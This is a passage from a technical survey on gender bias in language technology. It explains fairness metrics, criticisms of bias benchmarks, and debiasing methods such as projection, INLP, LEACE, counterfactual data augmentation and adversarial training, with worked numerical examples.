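The gap is the rate for women minus the rate for men, which is −16.5 percentage points for the surgeons. Researchers summarise the gaps for the 28 occupations in different ways. De-Arteaga and colleagues correlated them with women's share of each occupation. The correlation was 0.85 for their simplest classifier and still 0.74 after they deleted names and pronouns.

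Measuring gender bias in abuse detection requires two error rates, because the two kinds of error cause different harms. A false positive blocks a harmless message, and a false negative lets abuse through. Sun and colleagues describe metrics that compare each rate between a set of messages and the same messages with the genders swapped. If a filter blocks 12 of 100 harmless messages about women and 5 of the same messages rewritten to be about men, the false positive gap is 7 percentage points.

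Precision gaps are less stable than true positive rate gaps, because precision depends on who is in the test set. Imagine a classifier that recognises 90% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses, and wrongly labels as nurses 2% of 1,000 other women and 0.5% of 1,000 other men. Testing it on two different sets of 100 nurses gives opposite results:

| Test set | Nurses | Correctly labelled "nurse" | Wrongly labelled "nurse" | Precision |
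|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic: women | 90 | 81 | 20 | 80% |
| Realistic: men | 10 | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| Balanced: women | 50 | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| Balanced: men | 50 | 40 | 5 | 89% |

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, found this reversal in practice. On the original biographies, the precision gap correlated at 0.71 with women's share of an occupation. After they balanced the test set by removing people, the same trained model had a correlation of −0.89. The corresponding correlation for true positive rates hardly changed (0.78 and 0.75). They recommend using balanced test sets and several metrics.

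### What a fair result would be

These metrics rest on different ideas of fairness. Winogender and the gender swaps in abuse detection test for equal treatment, under which changing the gender in the input should change nothing else. The true positive rate gap tests for equal error rates. Other metrics test for agreement with the facts, usually labour statistics.

When a system is asked for a story about a nurse of unstated gender, it should make the nurse a woman half the time if the standard is equal treatment, but 90% of the time if the standard is US labour statistics. Error rates can't measure bias here, because neither a male nor a female nurse is a wrong answer. The choice of standard also affects how to interpret one of Caliskan and colleagues' best-known results, a correlation of 0.90 between the gender association of 50 occupation words and women's share of those jobs. This correlation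 shows that the embedding closely reflects actual employment, which counts as bias if the standard is equal treatment.

Labour statistics give a checkable target, but they describe one country in one year, and past discrimination may have shaped them. They are also a poor guide to stereotypes. For example, WinoBias counts accounting as stereotypically female because 61% of accountants were women. Some systems fail whether they are judged against labour statistics or written text. Women were 38.5% of US managers and about 5% of managers in a large collection of web news, but none of the three systems Rudinger and colleagues tested linked a female pronoun to "manager".

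Equalising some error rates between genders can prevent others from being equal. Suppose the nurse classifier recognised 90% of nurses of each gender and mislabelled 1% of everybody else as nurses. On the realistic test set, its precision would be 89% for women and 47% for men, because few of the men are nurses. When the proportion of nurses differs between genders like this, an imperfect classifier generally cannot equalise all three rates, so somebody has to decide which errors matter most.

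Some tests also let the model avoid guessing a gender. *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (2024) gave language models WinoBias sentences that it treated as ambiguous and added "unknown" to the possible answers. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite 640 short texts and counted an error whenever the rewrite added a gendered pronoun that the original did not support. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash got the gender wrong in fewer than 5% of the texts that already contained "he" or "she". When the original had "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gendered pronoun that fitted the stereotype. ProText is also one of the few tests here that cover people who use "they".

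Ignoring gender can also be a mistake. US law requires men but not women to register for a military draft, so a model that gives both the same answer is wrong about one of them. A test that only measures equal treatment would count the correct answer as bias. Angelina Wang and colleagues argued in 2025 that fairness tests should therefore also reward models for recognising differences between groups where they are real and relevant. The argument is persuasive for legal and medical facts, but less useful for the nurse in the story, where people disagree about whether the difference is relevant.

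### Undefined harms and faulty pairs

In a 2020 survey, Blodgett and colleagues traced much of this confusion to papers that never define bias. They called the research "rife with unstated assumptions" and asked researchers to explain why a system's behaviour is harmful, and to whom. Orgad and Belinkov illustrate the problem with a program that filters CVs. If its true positive rate is higher for men, it overlooks qualified women more often than qualified men, whereas a WEAT score doesn't show who would be harmed or how. A third of the papers they reviewed reported only intrinsic metrics.

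In 2021 Blodgett and colleagues examined the test items in StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender and catalogued their faults. One CrowS-Pairs item replaces "People from the Middle East" with "People from the Canada", so bad grammar alone could make the second sentence less probable. A pair meant to measure bias about disability contrasts "mentally ill people" with "white people". StereoSet contrasts an "overbearing" mother with an "accomplished" one but never mentions fathers, so a model that made "overbearing" more probable than "accomplished" for both parents would still appear biased against women.

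The developers of these tests had already checked their data. Five further crowdworkers reviewed each CrowS-Pairs item, and Nangia and colleagues report that 80% of a sample passed validation, compared with 62% for StereoSet. These figures come from the makers of CrowS-Pairs, and even so, a fifth of its sampled items did not pass. Nadeem and colleagues defend intrinsic tests by arguing that in a finished application it is hard to separate the pretrained model's bias from bias in the task data. This is a good reason to run an intrinsic test, but it does not show that any particular item is valid.

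In response to the criticism that the pronoun sentences are artificial, Sun and colleagues argue that people get them right, so machines should too. Crowdworkers gave the intended answer to Winogender's sentences 94.9% of the time. The GAP test instead uses natural sentences, in 4,454 passages from Wikipedia, but the passages are not matched pairs, so those about women may be harder or easier than those about men.

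Rudinger and colleagues make a more limited claim for their test, writing that it can demonstrate that a system is biased but cannot prove that it is unbiased. Zhao and colleagues give the same warning about WinoBias. The warning matters most for a debiased system, because its makers may have chosen their method because it improved the score.

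## Removing the gender direction from word and sentence vectors

The best-known way to debias a word embedding removes the quantity that the DirectBias score measures. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed it in the 2016 paper that defined the gender direction. It edits the vectors of an existing embedding, so it needs no retraining.

### Subtracting the projection

The method has four steps. The first is to find the gender direction, g, from pairs such as "she" and "he", as for DirectBias.

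The second step is to choose the neutral words. It is quicker to list the gender-specific words, such as "mother" and "waitress", and treat everything else as neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 gender-specific words using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier that expanded the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words. The classifier's F1 was only about 0.63 on words it had not seen, so the list contains a fair number of mistakes.

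The third step, neutralising, subtracts each neutral word's projection on g and rescales the vector to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

Here is an example with invented vectors. The first coordinate is the gender direction, with positive values for female. The second is positive for words that occur near talk of caring and negative for words that occur near talk of machines. The third measures how often a word occurs near talk of work.

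| Word | Original vector | Neutralised vector |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.80, 0.60) |
| nanny | (0.60, 0.48, 0.64) | (0, 0.60, 0.80) |
| engineer | (−0.60, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.80, 0.60) |
| mechanic | (−0.60, −0.48, 0.64) | (0, −0.60, 0.80) |

For "nurse", subtracting the projection of 0.60 leaves (0, 0.64, 0.48). This vector has length 0.80, so dividing it by 0.80 gives the new unit vector. With c = 1, DirectBias for the four words falls from 0.60 to 0.

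The fourth step, equalising, deals with gendered pairs that differ in more than gender. In the Google News embedding, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and neutralising "babysit" may not fix that. Equalising gives both words the same vector apart from gender. If ν is the pair's average without its gender component, the two words become

ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g and ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

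Suppose "grandmother" is (0.60, 0.80, 0) and "grandfather" is (−0.60, 0, 0.80). The neutralised "nurse" has a similarity of 0.64 to "grandmother" and 0.48 to "grandfather". Equalising changes the pair to (0.82, 0.40, 0.40) and (−0.82, 0.40, 0.40), which gives "nurse" a similarity of 0.56 to both.

Equalising also removes some useful differences. For example, "grandfather" can be used as a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", but "grandmother" can't, and a language model should treat the two words differently in that context. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered a softer version that balances reducing bias against keeping the original similarities between words, but it removed less bias.

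To test the full method, they had the embedding generate 150 analogies to "he is to she" before and after debiasing, and asked crowdworkers to judge them. The share that most workers considered stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the debiased one with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

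Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked at indirect bias. After they removed the gender direction, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations most closely associated with "softball" as opposed to "football", but "bookkeeper" still was. They had no correct answers to compare against, so they described the result only as promising.

### Confining gender to one coordinate

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) argued in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* that any mistake in this method's list of neutral words carries over into the vectors, and that full removal discards information about gender that medicine and social science need. Their alternative, GN-GloVe, stores that information in the last coordinate of each vector, so users can keep or drop it.

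GN-GloVe changes the training of GloVe, a standard program that fits word vectors to counts of how often words occur together. The new loss has three parts:

J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is GloVe's usual loss. J_D falls as the last coordinates of words that are male by definition move away from those of words that are female by definition. J_E is the sum of (v·w)² over the neutral words, where w is a word's vector without its last coordinate and v is the gender direction, the average difference between paired male and female words in those same coordinates. Minimizing J_E pushes each neutral word's w towards a right angle with v. The program re-estimates v at the start of each pass through the data.

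The method requires training an embedding from scratch, so it cannot modify existing vectors, as *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) points out. Sun and colleagues also doubted that either approach would extend to languages with grammatical gender.

Occupation words' projections onto the he–she line had an average size of 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 after Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection method. GN-GloVe was better at distinguishing word pairs that are gendered by definition from stereotyped ones. In a test of which of four word pairs best matches "he" and "she", it chose a pair like "waiter" and "waitress" 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the projection method and 80.2% for ordinary GloVe. On 40 items whose gendered pairs were not used in training, GN-GloVe scored 75%, the projection method 25% and ordinary GloVe 57.5%. Those items reuse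 just two gendered pairs, so they are weak evidence that projection damages gendered words in general.

### Why stereotyped words still group together

Subtracting a projection removes one coordinate but leaves any others that correlate with it. In the invented example, the similarity between "nurse" and "nanny" falls only from 0.97 to 0.96 after neutralising, and each word's nearest neighbour is still the one that shares its stereotype. The second coordinate is also still positive for both stereotypically female jobs and negative for both stereotypically male ones, so anyone can recover the erased gender from its sign.

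Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether real embeddings behave this way. They removed words that are gendered by definition and recorded each remaining word's bias in the original embedding, as its projection onto the line from "she" to "he". They then measured how much of that bias they could recover from the debiased vectors. For GN-GloVe, the original embedding is ordinary GloVe trained on the same text.

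| Test | Projection method, before → after | GN-GloVe, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters match original gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Correlation of original bias with neighbours' bias | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
| Same correlation, professions only | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |
| Classifier predicts original gender | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |

For the first row, they took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and used a standard algorithm to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The neighbour tests compared a word's original bias with the share of its nearest neighbours that were originally male-biased. For the last row, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. They also ran three WEAT tests on each of the two debiased embeddings, comparing men's and women's names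 with words for career and family, mathematics and arts, and science and arts. The associations remained statistically significant in all six tests.

Gonen and Goldberg concluded that both methods mostly hide the bias. They argued that the closeness of "nurse" to "she" matters less in practice than its closeness to other stereotyped words. A program trained on biased hiring decisions could learn to mark down one stereotypically female term and then mark down its neighbours, without using a pronoun.

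The percentages overstate how much stereotype remains. Among the most biased words were "breastfeeding" and "bra" on one side and "training camp" and "journeyman" on the other. These words differ in topic, so even an embedding without stereotypes would keep many of them apart. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but are close for good reason. Removing stereotypes therefore shouldn't be expected to reduce accuracy to chance. The small drops in the table still count against the methods, because removing most of the stereotype should have changed these figures more.

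### Removing more directions

If removing one direction is not enough, more can be removed. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) uses classifiers to find them. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. The classifier multiplies each coordinate of a vector by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. INLP removes the direction defined by these weights from every vector, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until no classifier does better than guessing.

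The next classifier, trained on the neutralised vectors in the example, would use the second coordinate. Removing that coordinate removes the gender information, but it also leaves "nurse" and "engineer" with the same vector, (0, 0, 0.60), so the vectors no longer distinguish the two jobs.

Real embeddings have many more coordinates, so they can lose some and remain useful. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, using 7,500 each of male-biased, female-biased and neutral words. The accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%, and the two clusters no longer matched gender. The choice of directions mattered as well as their number. Ten rounds reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions taken from hand-picked word pairs left it at 80.7%. On one standard test, the debiased vectors agreed with human judgements of word similarity better than the originals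 did.

A small neural network, however, still recovered the original gender 85.0% of the time. The type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance, so one classifier's failure to recover gender is weak evidence that the information is gone. Much of the neighbour bias also remained, with the correlation falling from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that some of this correlation may not reflect gender bias, since "chemist" will stay close to words for other sciences even after its gender information is removed.

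INLP may also remove more than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed a single direction, the difference between the average male-biased and average female-biased vectors. This prevented linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as INLP's 35 rounds did and changed words' neighbours less, although INLP had better WEAT scores.

### The LEACE theorem

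*LEACE* (2023) explains why removing one direction can be enough. Its central theorem is that a linear classifier can predict gender no better than by ignoring the vectors if and only if the average vector is the same for both genders. "Better" means a lower loss, for any convex loss, including the logarithmic loss that most classifiers minimise.

If the average vectors for the two genders are equal, a linear classifier can't predict gender better than by giving the same answer for every vector. With a convex loss, the loss at the average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses, so replacing every vector with the average for its gender never increases a linear classifier's loss. When the two averages are equal, this replacement makes all the vectors identical, and the classifier can only give the same answer for each. If the averages differ, a classifier can reduce the logarithmic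 loss by giving a little weight to the difference.

To debias vectors against linear classifiers, then, it is enough to make the two averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does this while moving the vectors as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. For two genders the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the female average minus the male average, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. The formula removes at most one dimension, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. On vectors from BERT, Ravfogel and colleagues had used 300 classifiers.

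In the example, δ is (1.20, 1.12, 0), and the fraction is a word's first coordinate divided by 1.20. LEACE therefore subtracts half of δ from the two female-stereotyped words and adds half of δ to the two male-stereotyped ones:

| Word | Original vector | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.08, 0.48) |
| nanny | (0.60, 0.48, 0.64) | (0, −0.08, 0.64) |
| engineer | (−0.60, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.08, 0.48) |
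| mechanic | (−0.60, −0.48, 0.64) | (0, 0.08, 0.64) |

Both averages are now (0, 0, 0.56). "Nurse" and "engineer" still differ, and the second coordinates of "nurse" and "mechanic" now have the same sign.

### What the theorem leaves open

A nonlinear rule still recovers gender from these four vectors. A word is female-stereotyped if its second coordinate is positive and its third is below 0.56, or if its second is negative and its third is above 0.56. No straight line can separate the two groups, but a small neural network could learn the rule.

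*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to close this gap by replacing INLP's linear classifier with a neural network. The LEACE paper notes, however, that erasers fitted against one type of nonlinear classifier generalise poorly to others. It conjectures that blocking every nonlinear classifier without badly damaging the vectors is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

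The same gap affects later layers of a neural network. The guarantee applies only at the layer where LEACE edits the vectors. The next layer transforms them nonlinearly and can make any remaining gender information detectable by a linear classifier again. *LEACE* therefore also proposes fitting a new eraser at each layer in turn, though it tested this on parts of speech, not gender.

A different problem arises even with purely linear classifiers, because equal averages over a whole dataset can hide differences within an occupation. Imagine equal numbers of women and men, where 90% of the women are nurses and 90% of the men are surgeons. Each person has a job coordinate J (+1 for nurses, −1 for surgeons) and a gender coordinate G (+1 for women, −1 for men). The only score that survives LEACE, up to scale, is J − 0.8G:

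| | Nurses | Surgeons | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0 |
| Men | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

The averages are equal, as the theorem requires. But among nurses, the score reveals everyone's gender, and female nurses now look less like nurses than male nurses do. With some noise in the data, a classifier would fail to identify more of the female nurses than the male nurses.

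Ravfogel and colleagues recognised the problem and trained each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation. They still warn that hiding gender from a classifier does not generally equalise error rates. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, LEACE reduced the typical gap in true positive rate from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose again to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the occupation classifier. *Debiasing Embeddings for Fairer Text Classification* (Bolukbasi, 2019) found on the same task that debiasing word vectors can even increase a classifier's bias.

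*Erasing the Wrong Thing* identifies rankings as another exception. Suppose every man scores 0, while three in four women score −1 and the rest score 3. Both averages are 0, but a randomly chosen man outranks a randomly chosen woman 75% of the time. This matters for any system that produces a shortlist.

### Does debiasing only blind the system?

Another objection applies to the whole approach, whether or not the erasure is complete. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the paper that introduced WEAT, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) argued that prejudice is the harmful part of what a program learns from text. Harmful and useful associations are the same kind of statistical pattern and differ only in their consequences, so no algorithm can find the harmful ones without knowledge of society. They wrote that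 prejudice "cannot be entirely eliminated from the system, but rather must be compensated for".

The draft takes human behaviour as its model, because people absorb stereotypes along with their language and can still choose to act fairly. It cites a laboratory study in which people's implicit bias did not predict how well they cooperated. On this view, subtracting the gender direction stops a system from detecting gender but does not teach it to act fairly. For example, a recruiter who cannot see gender also cannot notice that the system keeps leaving out female surgeons.

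Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that gender associations could provide useful statistics in some applications. But they recommend that developers "err on the side of neutrality" because biased embeddings can amplify stereotypes. They also respond to the objection that an embedding merely reflects society, and that people should debias society instead. They argue that computer systems that depend on embeddings affect society too, so less biased embeddings could help a little and should at least not make matters worse.

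The comparison with people has a weak point, since an occupation classifier, unlike a person, can't stop and think before acting unless somebody builds in that step. GN-GloVe is a partial compromise because it lets the developer choose whether to use gender. But the nurse example supports the objection, because removing gender overall made the scores less fair within each job. Both sides also assume that projection prevents a system from detecting gender, and Gonen and Goldberg's results suggest that it mostly doesn't.

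### Sentence vectors and pretrained models

A pretrained model has no fixed list of word vectors to correct. In *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) extended the projection method to whole sentences and called the result SENT-DEBIAS. They took natural sentences from sources including Wikipedia, Reddit and film reviews, and swapped gendered words to make pairs such as "his fans walked out" and "her fans walked out". They used the model's vectors for these sentences to estimate a gender subspace (one or more directions), then subtracted from each new sentence's vector its projection onto that subspace.

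The sentence-level method skips equalising because nobody can list every pair of sentences that ought to match. It also has no reliable way to identify neutral sentences, so it removes gender even from "she gave birth to me", where gender is part of the meaning.

Removing the gender subspace from BERT's sentence vectors reduced the average absolute effect size on six WEAT-style tests from 0.354 to 0.256. Applying the older word-level method to BERT's word vectors and then averaging those vectors raised the effect size to 0.861. Results varied across the six tests, and on one test of career and family words the effect size changed from 0.108 to −0.437, a larger bias in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning changes a model's vectors, so Liang and colleagues had to estimate the gender subspace again after each round.

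Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, examined what several debiasing methods do inside BERT and RoBERTa. They ran biographies through each model and measured how easily a probe could extract the person's gender from the vectors at each layer. Their score combines the probe's accuracy with how much data it needs, and a higher score means gender is easier to extract. In the unmodified models, the score was highest in the final layer.

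Of the four methods compared, including projection, only training the model from scratch on text with gendered words swapped clearly worked. It reduced BERT-large's final-layer score from 23.08 to 11.98, while further training of the finished model on the same kind of text reduced it only to 20.34.

A model's outputs can improve while its vectors encode more gender information. In the smaller BERT-base, further training with more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) improved the scores on CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and a third bias test, but the score for gender information in the final layer rose from 23.47 to 24.63. This resembles what Gonen and Goldberg found in word embeddings, since the tests that improved did not measure the gender information left in the vectors.

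Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count a layer as biased whenever gender is easier to extract from it than from an untrained network. A model that only encodes the word "she" in a biography would count as biased, so their scores do not separate stereotypes from gender information stated in the text. They conclude that debiasing has to happen during training, but they compared debiasing from the start of training with later correction only in BERT-large.

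## Changing the training data, the training objective or the final predictions

Editing vectors does not change the training data or the rest of the task system. Developers can instead change the text a model learns from, the objective it is trained to minimise, its final predictions, or the information attached to each input. The best-known results for these methods date from 2017 to 2019 and come from systems that pretrained models have largely replaced, so the figures are of historical interest. But each method still has the same requirements, and researchers still build on the technique of swapping genders in the data.

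### Training on both versions of a text

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a gender-swapped copy of each training example and keeps the correct answer the same. If 80% of the sentences about a secretary continue with "she", adding the swapped copies makes "he" and "she" equally common, and the model then minimizes its loss by giving each pronoun a probability of 0.5.

Lu and colleagues gave the method its name, and Zhao and colleagues developed it independently in the paper that introduced WinoBias. In the standard training corpus for coreference, over 80% of the people referred to with a gendered pronoun were men. Zhao and colleagues first replaced names with codes, because swapping only the pronoun in "John went to his house" would leave a man's name beside "her". With the code, the swapped sentence became "E1 went to her house". Crowdworkers then rewrote gendered phrases for the opposite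 gender, and the researchers extracted rules from the edits, such as "mother" to "father". "Her" needed two rules, since it can correspond to "him" or "his". The researchers then trained the system on both versions.

The table shows the size of the gap in F1 between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, on the half of WinoBias set aside for development.

| Neural coreference system | Gap where meaning decides | Gap where grammar decides | F1 on ordinary text |
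|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.6 | 13.5 | 67.7 |
| Names replaced | 21.3 | 16.1 | 66.4 |
| Names replaced, debiased embedding | 7.9 | 0.9 | 66.5 |
| Names replaced, swapped copies | 5.9 | 2.8 | 66.2 |
| All three | 1.1 | 2.1 | 66.3 |

On the final test set, the full combination reduced the gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical scores from 27.2 to 2.1 on sentences where the pronoun is resolved by meaning, and from 11.3 to 0.4 on those where grammar resolves it. This is the method's most famous result, but it depends partly on the debiased embedding. In the first group, the anti-stereotypical score rose by about as much as the pro-stereotypical score fell. In the second, the pro-stereotypical score fell from 88.6 to 78.4 while the anti-stereotypical score rose only from 77.3 to 78.0, so nearly all of the reduction in the gap came from extra mistakes on stereotypical sentences.

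Lu and colleagues reduced their own bias score by 66% by swapping gendered words in the training data, by 32% with a debiased embedding alone, and by 83% with both. They made their test pairs with the same kind of swapping, so the test's design accounts for some of the reduction. Combining methods can also overcorrect. In a second coreference program, swapping the data and then debiasing the embedding after training changed an average preference of 2.74 points for men into one of 2.03 points for women.

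In *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Park, Shin and Fung (2018) tried gender swapping on classifiers for sexist tweets. Their 18,000 training tweets came from searches for terms such as "feminazi", and a third were sexist. A classifier can learn from such data that the word "woman" is a sign of sexism, and may then flag "You are a good woman". The researchers used 576 matched pairs of sentences built from templates to compare the classifiers' error rates on sentences about men and women.

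In the best of the three networks, swapping plus a debiased embedding reduced the false negative gap from 30.1 to 0.6 percentage points and the false positive gap from 25.4 to 2.7. Later work often cites these as reductions of 98% and 89%. Swapping accounted for most of the reduction. It left gaps of 4.4 and 4.0 points alone, while the debiased embedding alone left gaps of 27.4 and 27.0. In another network, the combination left gaps of 15.7 and 9.6 points.

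The best network was still not a good detector, even with equal error rates. It ranked an abusive template sentence above a harmless one 66.7% of the time, barely more than before debiasing (63.3%) and not far above chance. Classifiers trained on a different set of 60,000 tweets, collected more systematically, had gaps of at most 4.5 points without debiasing. That set covers abuse in general, not only sexism, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Park and colleagues were mostly correcting for a badly sampled dataset.

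### Bad pairs and broken grammar

Swapping needs a list of word pairs, which can introduce its own problems. Lu and colleagues' hand-picked list pairs "manager" with "manageress", "tutors" with "governesses" and "governor" with "matron", so swapping replaces some ordinary job titles with rare or lower-status ones. To avoid turning "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth", they left a gendered word unchanged if it referred to a named person, which they could check only because coreference data marks who each word refers to. Swapping can still produce "he gave birth", even with this exception or with names replaced. Sun and colleagues add that the method doubles the size of the training set, and that the word list can be expensive to create for large or varied data.

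Grammatical gender causes more trouble. English marks gender on few words, so replacing them one at a time usually leaves a correct sentence. In Spanish, articles and adjectives have to agree with the noun. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, use this example:

- *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto* (the German engineer, a man, is very skilled)
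- *La ingeniera alemana es muy experta* (the same sentence about a woman)

Changing the noun's gender requires changing the article and both adjectives, but not *es* or *muy*. Replacing only the noun gives *El ingeniera alemán es muy experto*, which is ungrammatical. The rules also vary by language, since Hebrew verbs, unlike Spanish verbs, are marked for gender.

Their remedy has four steps. A program analyses the sentence to find each word's base form, its grammatical tags and the words it depends on. It changes the gender tag of one noun, works out which other tags must change, and generates the new word forms. For the third step, it chooses the set of tags m with the highest score:

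score(m) = Π φ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ), multiplied over the grammatical links between words i and j

The factor ψ, learned from annotated sentences, is high when the tags of two linked words fit together. The factor φ is α if a word keeps its original tag and 1 if it doesn't, which discourages needless changes. The researchers set α to about 2.7. The article *el* is linked only to its noun, so it becomes *la* if ψ is more than 2.7 times as high for a matching pair as for a mismatched one.

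On Spanish sentences that native speakers had converted by hand, the program produced the right form for 90% of the words but missed about a quarter of the tags that should have changed. It has particular trouble with sentences like *él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("he is an engineer and a writer"). Two nouns joined by "and" need not have the same gender, and the program has no information showing that both describe one person, so it may change *ingeniero* to *ingeniera* but leave *escritor* masculine.

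Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on a million Wikipedia sentences per language, with and without converted copies. In the Spanish model trained on the original text, the log probability of *El ingeniero bueno* ("the good engineer", male) was 3.7 higher than that of the feminine *La ingeniera buena*. Their method reduced the difference to 2.0. With naive swapping, the difference was 3.8, and the model gave the ungrammatical *El ingeniera bueno* a higher probability than either correct phrase. Their method reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5 across many phrases in four languages, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

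### Rewriting the swapped sentences

Swapped text can also damage a model's general command of language, because it differs from the text the model learned from. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (February 2026), Parihar, Parde and colleagues tried to fix this by having a larger model, Llama 3 8B, rephrase each swapped sentence with more context. They then discarded the 30% of rewrites with the most uncertain meaning, as measured by the smaller target model, and fine-tuned the target model on the rest.

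Five models (BERT, DistilBERT, T5, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B) were tested on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The table gives StereoSet's stereotype score (ideally 50) and language modelling score (ideally 100).

| | BERT, stereotype | BERT, language | GPT-2, stereotype | GPT-2, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 60.0 | 79.9 | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| Plain swapping | 58.6 | 68.4 | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| Context-aware swapping | 57.8 | 78.7 | 56.1 | 75.3 |

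The rewriting recovers most of the language ability that plain swapping loses, but reduces bias only slightly further. On CrowS-Pairs, BERT's score was 53.4 with rewriting and 55.0 with plain swapping, a difference of four sentence pairs out of 262. GPT-2 scored slightly worse with rewriting (50.8) than with plain swapping (50.0).

When Parihar and colleagues fine-tuned the debiased BERT and GPT-2, bias in classifying biographies and in judging whether one sentence follows from another was about the same as with plain swapping. BERT improved on a third task, rating how similar two sentences are. The main argument for the method is therefore fluency. The filter selects text that is clear to the target model, which doesn't rule out stereotypes added by the larger model. The method also treats gender as binary.

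### Preference pairs for chat models

Chat models can also learn from matched examples, but with one example in each pair marked as better. *GenderAlign* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides about 8,000 questions, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions from sexist sentences in existing datasets and passages on gender from five books, then gave an unbiased answer to each, which became the chosen one. The rejected answers came from a version of Llama 2 with no alignment training. Training a chat model on these pairs raises the probability of the chosen answers relative to the rejected ones.

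Human reviewers found that 99.7% of the chosen answers were unbiased, but only 50.4% of the rejected answers were biased. In about half the pairs, then, neither answer is biased, and the model learns to prefer the better-written one.

People ranked answers from three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a tenth of the questions held back for testing, with 3 points for the least biased answer and 1 for the most. The GenderAlign version averaged 2.51, the version with general training against harmful answers 1.91 and the unaligned model 1.58. On BBQ, a more independent test that uses multiple-choice questions to detect stereotypes, GenderAlign reduced the bias score from 3.0 to 0.4 where the text contains the answer, and from 2.2 to 0.3 where it does not. However, the model answered only 30.7% of the questions correctly, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing among BBQ's three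 options, and a model that answers almost at random will also show little bias.

The 13-billion-parameter version was more accurate (39.2%), but its bias scores fell less, from 4.1 to 2.8 and from 2.5 to 1.7. Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely the models' pronouns for each occupation followed US labour statistics. In the larger model, the average absolute correlation fell only from 0.592 to 0.546, which suggests that the training improved answers to questions about sexism much more than it weakened the model's associations between gender and jobs.

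### Training against an adversary

Adversarial debiasing changes the training objective. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trained two models together: a predictor that does the task, and an adversary that predicts gender from the predictor's output. In the biography sorter, the adversary would receive the probabilities for the 28 occupations and estimate whether the person is a woman. With weights W for the predictor and U for the adversary, the objectives are roughly

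adversary: minimise L_A(U, W) by changing U

predictor: minimise L_P(W) − α L_A(U, W) by changing W

L_P is the loss on the task, L_A is the loss on predicting gender, and α sets the balance between them. The adversary learns to use any information about gender in the predictor's output, and the predictor learns to do the task while revealing less of that information.

The adversary's inputs determine which kind of fairness training promotes. If the adversary receives only the model's output, training pushes the model towards making each prediction at the same rate for women and men. If it also receives the correct answer, the output helps it predict gender only when outputs differ between women and men with the same correct answer, so training pushes the model towards equal error rates.

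When the adversary's loss is subtracted from the task loss, a training step can still help the adversary. Suppose the gradient of the task loss L_P is (2, 1), the gradient of the adversary's loss L_A is (1, 0), and the weight α on the adversary's loss is 0.25. The combined gradient is (1.75, 1), and a step against it reduces both losses. Zhang and colleagues therefore first remove the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient, which leaves (0, 1). They then subtract α times the adversary's gradient to get (−0.25, 1). A step against this vector still reduces the task loss but increases the adversary's.

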